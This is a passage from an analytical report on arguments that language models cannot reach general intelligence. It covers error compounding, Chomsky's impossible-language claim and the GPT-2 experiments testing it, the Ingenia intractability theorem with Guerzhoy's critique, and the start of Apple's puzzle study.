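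He also dismisses tools and reflection loops there as outside additions that leave the model itself unchanged. That is a fair description, but it narrows his claim to the model alone. The argument has some force if the approach being judged is a bare model writing a long answer with no feedback, but if it is the system that people actually use, the additions are part of the approach.

### Varying the assumptions

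Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says that the algebra is correct and asks whether a model with recoverable errors would fit real systems better. One can test any argument built on a simplified model in a similar way, by turning each simplifying assumption into a number, varying it over the range that the evidence allows, and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

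LeCun's formula implicitly assumes that a model never repairs its errors. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model that repairs 72% of its errors has only a 6% chance of completing a 1,000-step task, while one that repairs 99% has a 90% chance. The claim that long answers without feedback are unreliable holds over most of that range of repair rates. But the claim that the problem is "not fixable" requires the repair rate to stay low whatever engineers do, which the growth in time horizons since 2025 makes hard to believe.

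The same check applies to forecasts based on METR's trend. Suppose someone expects agents to do 27-hour tasks with 99% reliability soon, because they already succeed at them half the time. With a constant failure rate and a doubling every 3.6 months, it would take about 22 months. With $k = 0.6$, it would take about three years, or almost six if the doubling time returned to the seven months that METR measured in 2025. These estimates also assume that the curve keeps its shape and that the work resembles METR's tasks.

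## Chomsky's claim that language models learn impossible languages just as easily

LeCun expects language models to fail because they make too many mistakes, while the linguist Noam Chomsky objects that they can learn too much. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued that people are born with a "universal grammar" that limits which languages they can learn, while programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". The essay begins with the hope that such programs are an early sign of AGI, but they argued that machines cannot reach real understanding as long as programs of this kind dominate the field.

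Chomsky went further in an interview published the next month, *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023). He called it "obvious" that language models are "incapable in principle" of shedding light on how people acquire language, because they do just as well with impossible languages. He compared them to a physics theory that lists things that happen and things that can't happen without distinguishing them.

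Researchers can test the claim of equal ease by altering English, training a model on the result and seeing how well it learns.

### Rules that count words

In this debate, an impossible language is one that no child could acquire in the ordinary way. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, gives the standard example. English turns "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" by moving the "will" of the main clause to the front, however many words come before it. Moving the third word would give the same result here, but it would turn "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" Moving the first "will" would fail on "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", where the second one has to move. The correct rule depends on constituents, which are groups of words, such as "the dog in the corner",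 that behave as a unit.

Human languages have many rules like this, and linguists know of no human language with a rule that works only by counting words. Chomsky argues that this is because the human language faculty does not allow such rules.

It is hard to test whether people can learn impossible languages. Raising children on one would be deeply unethical, as Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, but adults have tried to learn them. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes brain scans that compared how people process structural rules and rules about word positions. In one such study, by Musso and colleagues in 2003, a brain region associated with syntax became less and less involved as people learned rules about word positions. Yet *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell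 and Mahowald, 2026) reports that they learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Hunter suggests that people may do this with other mental faculties. In that case, "impossible" means only that nobody could pick the language up as a child does, and a model that learns a counting rule has done something that adults can do too.

### Altered English in GPT-2

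The essay linked its claim about equal ease to a single experimental paper, a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers of an older kind of network. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran a larger test with GPT-2 small, a transformer from 2019. They altered every sentence in BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words, in about a dozen ways. They then trained five new models on each version, each from a different random starting point.

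Their basic measure was surprisal, which is high when a model has given a low probability to the token that actually comes next:

$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of 20 means that the average surprisal is the same as if every token had a probability of 1 in 20.

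Perplexity was lowest for ordinary English and highest for English with the tokens of each sentence shuffled into a new random order. It was second highest for fixed shuffles, which use one arbitrary order for all sentences of five tokens, another for all sentences of six, and so on. Rearranging only a few neighbouring tokens at a time raised perplexity less, and reversing all or part of each sentence raised it only slightly.

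The counting rules made little difference to perplexity either. In one version, "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", where S marks the singular and always comes four words after the verb. In the control version, S comes directly after "clean". One marker among many words hardly affects the average, so Kallini and colleagues also measured the surprisal of the marker itself. It was lowest in the control version, though GPT-2 did learn to expect the marker four words later. Looking inside the models, they found that GPT-2 predicted the marker in the same way in each version, by moving information about the subject to the position just before the marker. It learned to do this earlier in training in the control version.

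For GPT-2 small, "equal facility" is false if taken literally. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the hard versions are merely random or more complex. They are right about the random shuffle, because ten different words can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders and no learner can predict which order the shuffle will produce. They also have a point about the fixed shuffles, since a model has to learn a separate arbitrary order for every sentence length.

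Another alteration is harder to explain away. It puts the first, third and fifth tokens (and so on) at the start of the sentence and the rest after them, which would give "He his messy cleans very bookshelf". That is one short rule, and it is reversible, so every English sentence corresponds to exactly one altered sentence with the same probability. The surprisals in a sentence add up to

$$-\log_2 P(w_1,\dots,w_n)$$

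which is therefore the same in both versions for a perfect predictor. If GPT-2 does worse on the altered version, as it did, the difference must come from how GPT-2 learns. Kallini and colleagues suspect an inductive bias, meaning a built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. In their view, GPT-2 learns best when words that help to predict each other are close together, and this alteration separates neighbours.

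### What the counting test compares

A bias towards nearby words could also explain the result for the counting rule, and this is Hunter's objection. In the control version the marker is next to its verb, so the test compares a counting rule with no displacement at all. Linguists are struck by something else. Related words are often far apart in human languages, but it is always structure that determines how far. A fair test would give the counting rule a structural rival that also moves the marker away, for example to the end of the verb's object:

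| Four words after the verb | After the object |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |

Hunter admits that this would take work, because linguists disagree about where some constituents end and a program would have trouble finding them in a large text. Hunter also doesn't predict which rule a language model would learn more easily. The objection doesn't dispute Kallini and colleagues' numbers, but it means they don't show that GPT-2 shares the human preference for structure over counting.

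Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, question whether surprisal measures grammaticality. They gave eight trained models sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and compared them with versions ending in "water cold", "cold tears" and "cold laptops", using 50 sentences of each type. If surprisal tracked grammar, it should have been highest for the ungrammatical "water cold". Instead, surprisal for "water cold" was no higher than for "cold tears" in seven of the models and lower in the eighth, while "cold laptops" had the highest surprisal in all eight. High surprisal is evidently not specific to bad grammar. This is less of a problem for experiments that train separate models on the same words in different orders, because strange meanings can't explain the differences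 between those models.

### Nine languages, and mixed results

The most direct challenge came in October 2025, when Ziv, Lan and Chemla published *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in English, Danish, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The ordinary language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.89). The ordinary languages also did not separate as a group from the altered ones, because Russian, Italian and all their altered versions were harder for GPT-2 than any version of the other seven languages.

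The count ignores how large each difference was, and most of the curves nearly coincided. It also depends on which alterations are included. In eight of the nine languages, GPT-2 learned the ordinary version more easily than one with neighbouring tokens swapped. But 14 of the 26 results that went against expectation came from two other alterations. One swaps only the first and third tokens of a sentence, and the other reverses the whole sentence, which Ziv and colleagues say is not directly at odds with hierarchical structure. Without these two, 24 of 36 results go the expected way, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 6.5% of the time. This comparison can't settle the question, because it drops alterations after the results are known.

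Ziv and colleagues also divided text into tokens differently and used different training settings. They concede that such choices might reverse the results, but argue that a sound measure shouldn't be so sensitive to them. That seems right, and it counts against the earlier positive result as much as against their own negative one.

Studies disagree about how hard reversed English is for GPT-2 to learn. Kallini and colleagues found it slightly harder than ordinary English, and Ziv and colleagues found it slightly easier. In February 2026, Wang and Ma found it much harder in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*. On BabyLM, the model's final loss, a measure proportional to average surprisal, was 1.26 times as high for reversed English as for ordinary English. They also tested a counting rule that puts "NOT" at the end of a sentence with an odd number of words and at the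 start of one with an even number. This rule made the loss 1.96 times as high on 10,000 simple generated sentences, but only 0.97 times as high on BabyLM, where it was therefore no harder than ordinary English. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, showed little difference on the simple sentences. Wang and Ma trained each model only once and say the pattern needs to be replicated.

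### Larger models

All these training experiments used small networks. In November 2026, *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues) repeated the comparison with models of up to 14 billion parameters, over a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. The table gives the increase in perplexity over the matching version of ordinary English.

| Altered version | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
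|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Every other token first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

The gap almost disappears on the counting rule, which matters most to linguists. This is the best evidence so far for Chomsky's claim about programs like ChatGPT. Jia and colleagues credit the size of the models, but size can't be the main cause. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, had a gap of only 2.2%, while a Llama model twice as large had one of 14.5%. The larger models had also read enormous amounts of ordinary text before they were fine-tuned on the altered versions, so they were more like English speakers learning one odd rule than newborns learning a first language. Nobody has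 shown how a large model would do if it learned the altered language first.

Learning something more slowly is also different from never learning it. In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) observe that claims of a bias towards human languages have been based largely on how efficiently models learn from their data.

### How each side can assume its answer

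Bowers and Mitchell say that a model's success in learning an impossible language falsifies the view that models learn as people do, but they treat a model's failure as uninformative because, they argue, any learner must do badly on some kinds of data. The theorems they cite do imply that every learner has such limits, but they don't imply that a model will have trouble with the same languages as people. By this standard, no experiment could show that models find impossible languages harder. The theorems are also hard to reconcile with the essay Bowers and Mitchell are defending, which calls ChatGPT "by design, unlimited" in what it can learn.

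The definition of "impossible" can also assume the answer. Ziv and colleagues use the word only for languages that violate innate, specifically linguistic biases, and whether people have such biases is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. Someone who doubts that these biases exist can still accept the experiments, since reversing a sentence doesn't depend on any theory of the mind, but has no reason to call the languages they test impossible.

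Their opponents assume the answer when they treat any difficulty as human-like. Randomly shuffled text is hard for every learner, even one that has nothing in common with people. And when a model and a person struggle with the same language, their reasons may differ. Leivada and colleagues note that people quickly forget the exact words they have just heard, while a transformer can look back at them. To show that GPT-2's difficulties are human-like, one would have to know which altered languages people find harder, and why.

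Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the 2024 experiments, now say that the productive question is what a model's pattern of successes and failures reveals about its biases. This is a sensible research programme, but if every pattern is informative, none can count as a failed prediction, so the programme can't also serve as evidence that models learn like people. Kallini and Potts come closer to a test when they ask for explicit hypotheses linking a feature of a model to a feature of people. For example, limiting how well a model remembers earlier words might make its preferences more like ours.

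### From language to general intelligence

If models did learn every language with equal ease, they wouldn't help explain why human languages avoid counting rules, and Chomsky's comparison with a useless physical theory would be fair on this narrow point. But they might still show what a learner can work out from text without an innate grammar, or how a network can represent the structure of a sentence. Linguists have often dismissed language models as accounts of performance (how people use language) rather than competence (the knowledge behind it). Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers this dismissal premature.

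Applying this claim to AGI requires a separate argument, because this report defines AGI in terms of work, and no job requires a person to be unable to learn certain languages. A system that could learn both English and languages children can't learn would seem to have an ability people lack. The claim counts against language models reaching AGI only if general intelligence requires a learner with limits like ours, and someone who expects language models to reach AGI has no reason to accept that.

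The essay supports this premise by saying that true intelligence includes knowing what could and could not be the case. But the premise uses "impossible" to mean a language that no child could acquire, while this argument uses it to mean an event that can't happen. A model that has learned to put a marker four words after the verb might still be able to tell that nobody drinks laptops. The models that Leivada and colleagues tested did assign a low probability to cold laptops as a drink, though this doesn't prove that they understood why.

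The premise is also too broad. It would imply that the adults in the 2003 study lacked intelligence because they learned a version of Italian with impossible rules, and nobody drew that conclusion.

Chomsky and colleagues have a better argument in the fact that children learn language from what they call minuscule data. A learner that considers only a few kinds of grammar can settle on the right one sooner. Bowers and Mitchell add that language models need many orders of magnitude more data than a child. An optimist about language models can check this and agree. It is good evidence that the models learn inefficiently, and a reason to doubt them wherever examples are scarce. But it is weak evidence about work for which there are plenty of examples, and it falls well short of showing that the approach cannot work.

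The essay also predicted that a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone. Current models read the sentence correctly, but this is weak evidence because it is a well-known example, like Bar-Hillel's "pen" sentence.

GPT-2 small learned ordinary English more easily than shuffled English, but it was nowhere near general intelligence. Optimists therefore can't infer from such a result that language models can reach general intelligence, just as pessimists can't infer the opposite from Chomsky's claim.

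### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Each side in this dispute has been able to explain away results it didn't expect. The remedy is for both sides to state, before anyone trains a model, which result would count against them, and to agree that the test measures the property they disagree about. Kallini and colleagues did part of this in 2024. They wrote that if the models learned possible and impossible languages equally well, that would support Chomsky's claim for the models tested, and that a difference would call it into question. They also invited opponents to propose better test languages. But they chose the original languages themselves, and Hunter's objection came after the results.

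In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together. They write down their predictions, agree on the method and the analysis, and often appoint a neutral party to run the experiment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to exchanges of critiques and replies. In 2025 a large team published such a test of two theories of consciousness, with 256 participants and predictions that supporters of each theory had approved in advance. Some of each theory's predictions failed, and everyone could see which ones, though supporters didn't give up their theories.

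For impossible languages, the two sides could start from Hunter's pairs. They would have to agree on where a verb's object ends, on which languages to include, and on training models from scratch several times with the same settings. They could measure surprisal only at the marker, since averaging over all words hides the effect. If models learned the structural rule clearly faster in most languages, Chomsky's side would have to withdraw the claim of "equal facility" for those models. If models learned both rules equally fast, the other side would have to stop claiming that they share the human preference for structure. The same experiment with adult volunteers would show whether people have this preference when they learn a rule in a laboratory. Both sides currently infer this from very few studies.

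None of this would test the step to general intelligence. To test that step, a sceptic would have to name a kind of work that a learner without human limits should be unable to do, and an optimist would have to agree that failing at it would count against the approach.

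## The 2024 proof that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to prove that nobody can build a human-like mind by training a machine on examples of human behaviour, because the time and data required would be astronomical. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a human-like machine is possible in principle. But they hold that any system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

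The 2024 result is called the Ingenia theorem. The proof is valid for the problem of learning from arbitrary data, which may be much harder than learning from human behaviour.

### An engineer with every advantage

The theorem is named after an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Real training data has gaps and mistakes, and much of it comes from web pages that don't record who did what in which circumstances. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable even for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for everyone else.

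Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it, and both are strings of zeros and ones. In the formal problem, AI-by-Learning, Ingenia receives a supply of such examples and has to find a program for an algorithm $A$. With probability at least $\delta(n)$, the algorithm must satisfy

$$p_A \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{D}$ | The distribution that the examples come from, meaning how often each pair of situation and behaviour occurs |
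| $n$ | The length of a situation in bits, a measure of its complexity ($\mathcal{D}_n$ is the distribution for that length) |
| $s$, $A(s)$ | A situation, and what the algorithm does in it |
| $B$, $B_s$ | All possible behaviours, and those that a person might show in situation $s$ |
| $p_A$ | The probability that $A(s)$ is one of the behaviours in $B_s$, for a random situation from $\mathcal{D}_n$ |
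| $K$ | The longest program that Ingenia has room to store |
| $\delta(n)$ | How often Ingenia's method has to find a good enough algorithm |
| $\epsilon(n)$ | How far the algorithm has to beat random guessing |

The standard for success is very low. Suppose there are 256 possible behaviours and a person might show 64 of them in any given situation. An algorithm that picks at random will look human 25% of the time, and Ingenia's algorithm has to do only slightly better. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can shrink as situations get more complex, as long as it stays above $1/n^d$ for some fixed number $d$. With $d = 2$ and situations of 1,000 bits, a score of 25.0001% is enough. The probability $\delta(n)$ that Ingenia's method produces such an algorithm can be just as small, so the method may fail on almost every attempt.

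Van Rooij and colleagues also guarantee that a suitable program exists and allow every candidate algorithm to be fast, so any difficulty must come from finding the program, not running it.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is a reduction. It shows that an efficient method for solving AI-by-Learning could also be used to efficiently solve another problem that computer scientists already have reason to think is intractable.

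That other problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of $n$ bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of length at most $k$ predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length predicts more than a share

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-c}}}$$

of them, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. For strings of 1,000 bits and $c = 0.5$, the second term is about one in three billion, so the best program is practically tossing a coin. The task is to say which of the two is true.

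Perfect-vs-Chance is hard even though perfection and guesswork are far apart, and cryptography shows why. A good cipher with a secret key can produce labels that look exactly like coin tosses to anyone without the key, although a short program containing the key predicts all of them. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for a vast range of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe no such methods exist.

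The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some learning method $M$ solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give $M$ the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and set $K$ equal to $k$.
3. Run $M$, and test the program it finds on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

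This procedure nearly always gives the right answer. If no program of the permitted length can beat guessing, $M$ can't find one. If a perfect program exists, each run of $M$ has probability $\delta$ of finding a program that beats guessing, so enough runs make a success almost certain. With $\delta$ at 1%, 500 runs have a 99.3% chance of at least one success. All the steps are efficient, so the procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. If no efficient solution to Perfect-vs-Chance is possible, then $M$ can't exist.

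### One symbol with two meanings

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the mistake in the second step. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, so $M$ learns from human behaviour. The second step applies $M$ to strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people. $M$ could learn well from human behaviour and still fail completely on these, in which case the procedure would give wrong answers and there would be no contradiction.

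The step is valid only if $M$ can learn from every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. According to Guerzhoy, this is required in the appendix to the proof, where $M$ has to succeed "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof can work, but it shows only that no efficient method can learn everything that a short, fast program can generate. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s, when Leslie Valiant founded the mathematical theory of learning.

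The proof works if $\mathcal{D}$ stands for any distribution, but its conclusion is then not about people. For the theorem to be about AI, $\mathcal{D}$ has to stand for human behaviour, and the proof doesn't establish that version without the further premise that human behaviour is among the distributions that are hard to learn. The proof contains no evidence for this premise, and anyone who expects machine learning to reach AGI will reject it. The argument "Predicting text is not thinking" has the same weakness.

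### Dark images and bright ones

Guerzhoy also shows, without relying on this diagnosis, that something must be wrong with the proof. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with something else without changing the mathematics.

In 2012, a neural network learned to classify pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The right category, out of 1,000, was among its five best guesses about 85% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Yet if the situations are photographs and the behaviours are the names of what is in them, the same five steps lead to the conclusion that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable.

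Guerzhoy suggests a simpler task, telling dark images from bright ones, to answer the possible objection that the previous task is intractable and the engineers got lucky. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255, and an image counts as dark if its average is below 128. A learning method can compute the average brightness of each example and put a cut-off anywhere between the brightest dark image and the darkest bright one. It can then misjudge a new image only if its average falls between those two. After 999 examples, the chance of this is at most 2 in 1,000, however many pixels the images have. The task is therefore tractable, but the same proof would imply that it is intractable.

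Given the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, this method will average the bits and look for a cut-off, although the labels may depend on a secret key. It will find nothing useful even when a perfect program exists, and the procedure will wrongly answer that there is none. We can't infer from this failure how well the method judges images.

Van Rooij and colleagues exclude trivial kinds of algorithm by requiring that Ingenia's programming language can express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite automata. This doesn't block the substitution, because it restricts how Ingenia may write the answer, not what the data looks like. A neural network can also compare an average with a cut-off.

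### Worst cases and inductive bias

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about logic puzzles. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "$x$ is true or $y$ is false or $z$ is true", and the task is to determine whether they can all hold at once. SAT is NP-hard, so experts doubt that any method solves every puzzle efficiently. But a puzzle is easy if none of its conditions contains more than two variables. For example, "$x$ is true or $y$ is true" means that if $x$ is false, $y$ must be true, and a program can follow such implications from one variable to the next until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. So knowing that SAT is hard in the worst case isn't enough to tell whether a particular puzzle is hard.

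The theorem shows that some distributions are hard to learn, but not that human behaviour is one of them. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar.

A learning method can take advantage of such structure through its inductive bias. The network that classified ImageNet in 2012 was convolutional, so it detected the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This suits photographs, because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears, but it would be little use for data without that regularity. Under one version of the "no free lunch" theorem, explained in lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, every learning algorithm fails on at least one distribution, so every method has to specialise in some way. Failing on some distributions is therefore not evidence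 that a method will fail on the one we care about.

In the extreme case, a method could ignore the data and output a built-in program that behaves like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that such a program exists, so this method solves the problem for a single fixed distribution of human behaviour. That doesn't help engineers, because nobody knows what program to build in. But it does mean that a proof of this kind has to cover a family of distributions wide enough that no single built-in program works for all of them.

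Children may be an even better substitution than images. If human thought is computation, a child's brain runs a learning method that produces human-like behaviour within about twenty years, so "any learning method" should include it. The comparison is imperfect because children also ask questions and try things out, while Ingenia has only the examples to learn from. A defender of the theorem could add that children start life with a great deal of useful structure, which engineers have no feasible way of finding. That may be true, but it is a claim about how hard it is to find the right inductive bias, and it would need its own proof.

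### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy doesn't show that learning human behaviour is tractable. The success with images shows only that the proof is faulty, and a faulty proof can have a true conclusion. Nobody may ever find an inductive bias that suits human behaviour as a whole, and a sceptic may still build a reasonable case from several weaker arguments. Guerzhoy sees fundamental barriers to repairing the proof but doesn't claim that they are insurmountable. A repair would need at least the following:

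1. A mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, precise enough to prove theorems about.
2. A family of distributions that all fit this definition and are so varied that no single inductive bias suits them all.
3. A reduction that turns every case of a known hard problem into a member of this family, instead of into arbitrary strings.
4. If only part of human behaviour turns out to be hard to learn, a reason to think that this part matters.

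The need for the last item is less obvious. People can carry out complicated algorithms, including ciphers, with pen and paper, which seems to bring hard problems into human behaviour. A clerk could, for example, encrypt messages with a secret key that is as long as the messages and never reused. No machine or other person could learn to predict the clerk's output, so it would be odd to count this against the machine.

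A better example would be a procedure that people can learn from each other but machines can't learn. Guerzhoy sees two difficulties with finding one. First, people rarely carry out long procedures in their heads, and learning may get easier if the data includes their written working, much as intermediate steps can turn an intractable learning problem into ordinary perceptron training. Second, most of the complicated algorithms that people carry out probably already exist as computer code, which could also be in the training data.

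Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds a less convincing objection. Claims of intractability usually rely on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Guerzhoy suggests that this assumption may beg the question here, because physical processes on Earth have already produced organisms that use language. If producing them is intractable given P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. A third possibility is that producing them was a single instance that may have been feasible even though the general problem is intractable, since intractability concerns how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem. Guerzhoy's comparison with SAT depends on this same distinction between a hard problem and an easy instance.

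### Could any test count against the theorem?

Van Rooij and colleagues direct the theorem at people who say that AGI is inevitable and close. They argue that a search is bound to succeed in practice only if there is a tractable procedure for it, so anyone who claims inevitability must prove that such a procedure exists and that they have it. They are right about the burden of proof, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But one can reject the claim for lack of evidence without the theorem, which would add something only if it showed that no such procedure can exist for human behaviour. They also go well beyond denying inevitability, calling it astronomically unlikely that a system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind.

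They realise that this seems to conflict with the AI systems people use every day. They argue that AI systems look human in casual tests but that the likeness disappears when researchers test more rigorously, so anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough".

This is sound advice, and they cite cases where a stricter test did expose a difference. But treating it as a consequence of the theorem is a problem, because it then explains away every possible result. Failing a test is taken to confirm the theorem, and passing is taken to show that the test was too easy. Ritola's man who grew surer of his government's policy with each leak that contradicted it reasoned the same way.

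The low standard in the formal problem suggests a fairer test, in which the situation is the beginning of a sentence and the behaviours are all the words that might come next. After "The dog in the corner will", a person might write only a few of the words in a dictionary, so a random choice will usually be wrong. A language model's choice will nearly always be right, which is far above chance. Yet van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard.

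They could answer that the standard applies only "for sufficiently large $n$", so success in short and simple situations doesn't show that a system meets it. This is correct, but then no finite set of tests could show that a system fails it either. The claim that existing systems fail the standard is therefore deduced from the theorem, not observed, and it has the same problem with the distribution.

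To make the theorem's application testable, its defenders would have to choose a measure of complexity in advance, such as the number of earlier events that affect what a person does next. They could then predict that, for a given amount of training, a system's agreement with people will fall towards chance as this number grows. If agreement did not fall over a thousandfold increase, that would be good evidence that human behaviour is not one of the hard distributions. The growth in METR's time horizons suggests this, but METR measures whether agents succeed, not whether they act like people.

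### Replies from 2023 to 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues first circulated their result as a preprint in 2023. In their proof, a computer must be able to sample $\mathcal{D}$ efficiently, so $\mathcal{D}$ is not completely arbitrary. Guerzhoy reads the paper, and a social media post by van Rooij from 2023, as implying that this restriction matters. But it excludes too little to answer the objection, since it allows streams of meaningless symbols and the output of ciphers. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains that there are probably many distributions that a computer can sample efficiently but whose probabilities it can't compute efficiently. A next-token predictor has to compute probabilities, so the proof seems to allow data that no language model could match even in principle.

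In a February 2024 talk, van Rooij described the proof's result more accurately. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), the theorem is that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Additional assumptions might therefore make the problem easier, and the structure of human behaviour is a plausible source of them.

Van Rooij and Guest drop that qualification when they later restate the result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning, and cite the theorem as proof. In the 2025 preprint, they write that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way. In the version published in 2026, they change this to "cannot realistically" and limit the claim to approximation across all domains.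 They also allow, in a footnote to the preprint, that AI systems may imitate people on "well-circumscribed tasks". These changes make the claim more careful, but they don't address the objection, because van Rooij and Guest still give no reason to think that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions. The footnote also makes the claim harder to test, since one can call almost any task well-circumscribed once a machine has done it.

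The same article also argues, without relying on the theorem, that a model that predicts human behaviour may still not explain it. People had tables that predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. This argument is a good reason for psychologists not to treat language models as theories of the mind, but it has no bearing on how well a machine could learn to behave like a person.

### Proving too much

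An argument proves too much if its form would also rule out something that exists or works. One can check for this by replacing the argument's subject with something everyone agrees is feasible and seeing whether every step still holds. This doesn't require finding the faulty step first. A reader who can't follow the reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance can still see that it contains nothing about people and would apply equally to telling dark images from bright ones.

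The substitute has to satisfy every premise that the argument uses. Wantzel's proof about doubling the cube passes the check because it depends on a property of the cube root of two that the square root of two lacks. The proof correctly fails for the square root of two, which can be constructed with straightedge and compass.

The check shows that something is wrong, but not what. In the eleventh century, for example, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, because a being greater than any other we can conceive would be less great if it existed only in the mind. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. Many readers took this as a sign that the argument fails, but philosophers still disagree about which step is at fault. Similarly, the dark images don't show whether the error in the Ingenia theorem is in the formal definition or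 in the reduction. Guerzhoy had to identify what needs repair separately, by finding the two meanings of $\mathcal{D}$.

Optimists can also fail the check, for example by arguing that machine learning will reproduce human behaviour because nobody has proved that it can't. By the same reasoning, SAT must have an efficient algorithm, because nobody has proved that it doesn't.

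## Apple's "Illusion of Thinking": from a failed test to a permanent limit

Van Rooij and colleagues based their claim about the limits of AI on a theorem. In June 2025, six Apple researchers made a related claim based on experiments in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Past a certain size, the models hardly ever solved the puzzles. Later experiments support neither the people who concluded that these models cannot reason at all nor those who concluded that the tests were broken.

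### Puzzles of increasing size

The best-known of the four puzzles is Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, sits on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on top of a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, one has to move the $n-1$ smaller disks out of the way, then the largest disk, and then the smaller ones back on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore

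$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

and each extra disk roughly doubles the work.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where success fell to about zero (varies by model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to another peg | $2^n - 1$ | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Get $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river | Roughly proportional to $n$ | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
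| Blocks World | Rearrange $n$ blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to $n$ | 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for the small puzzles and three for the larger ones.

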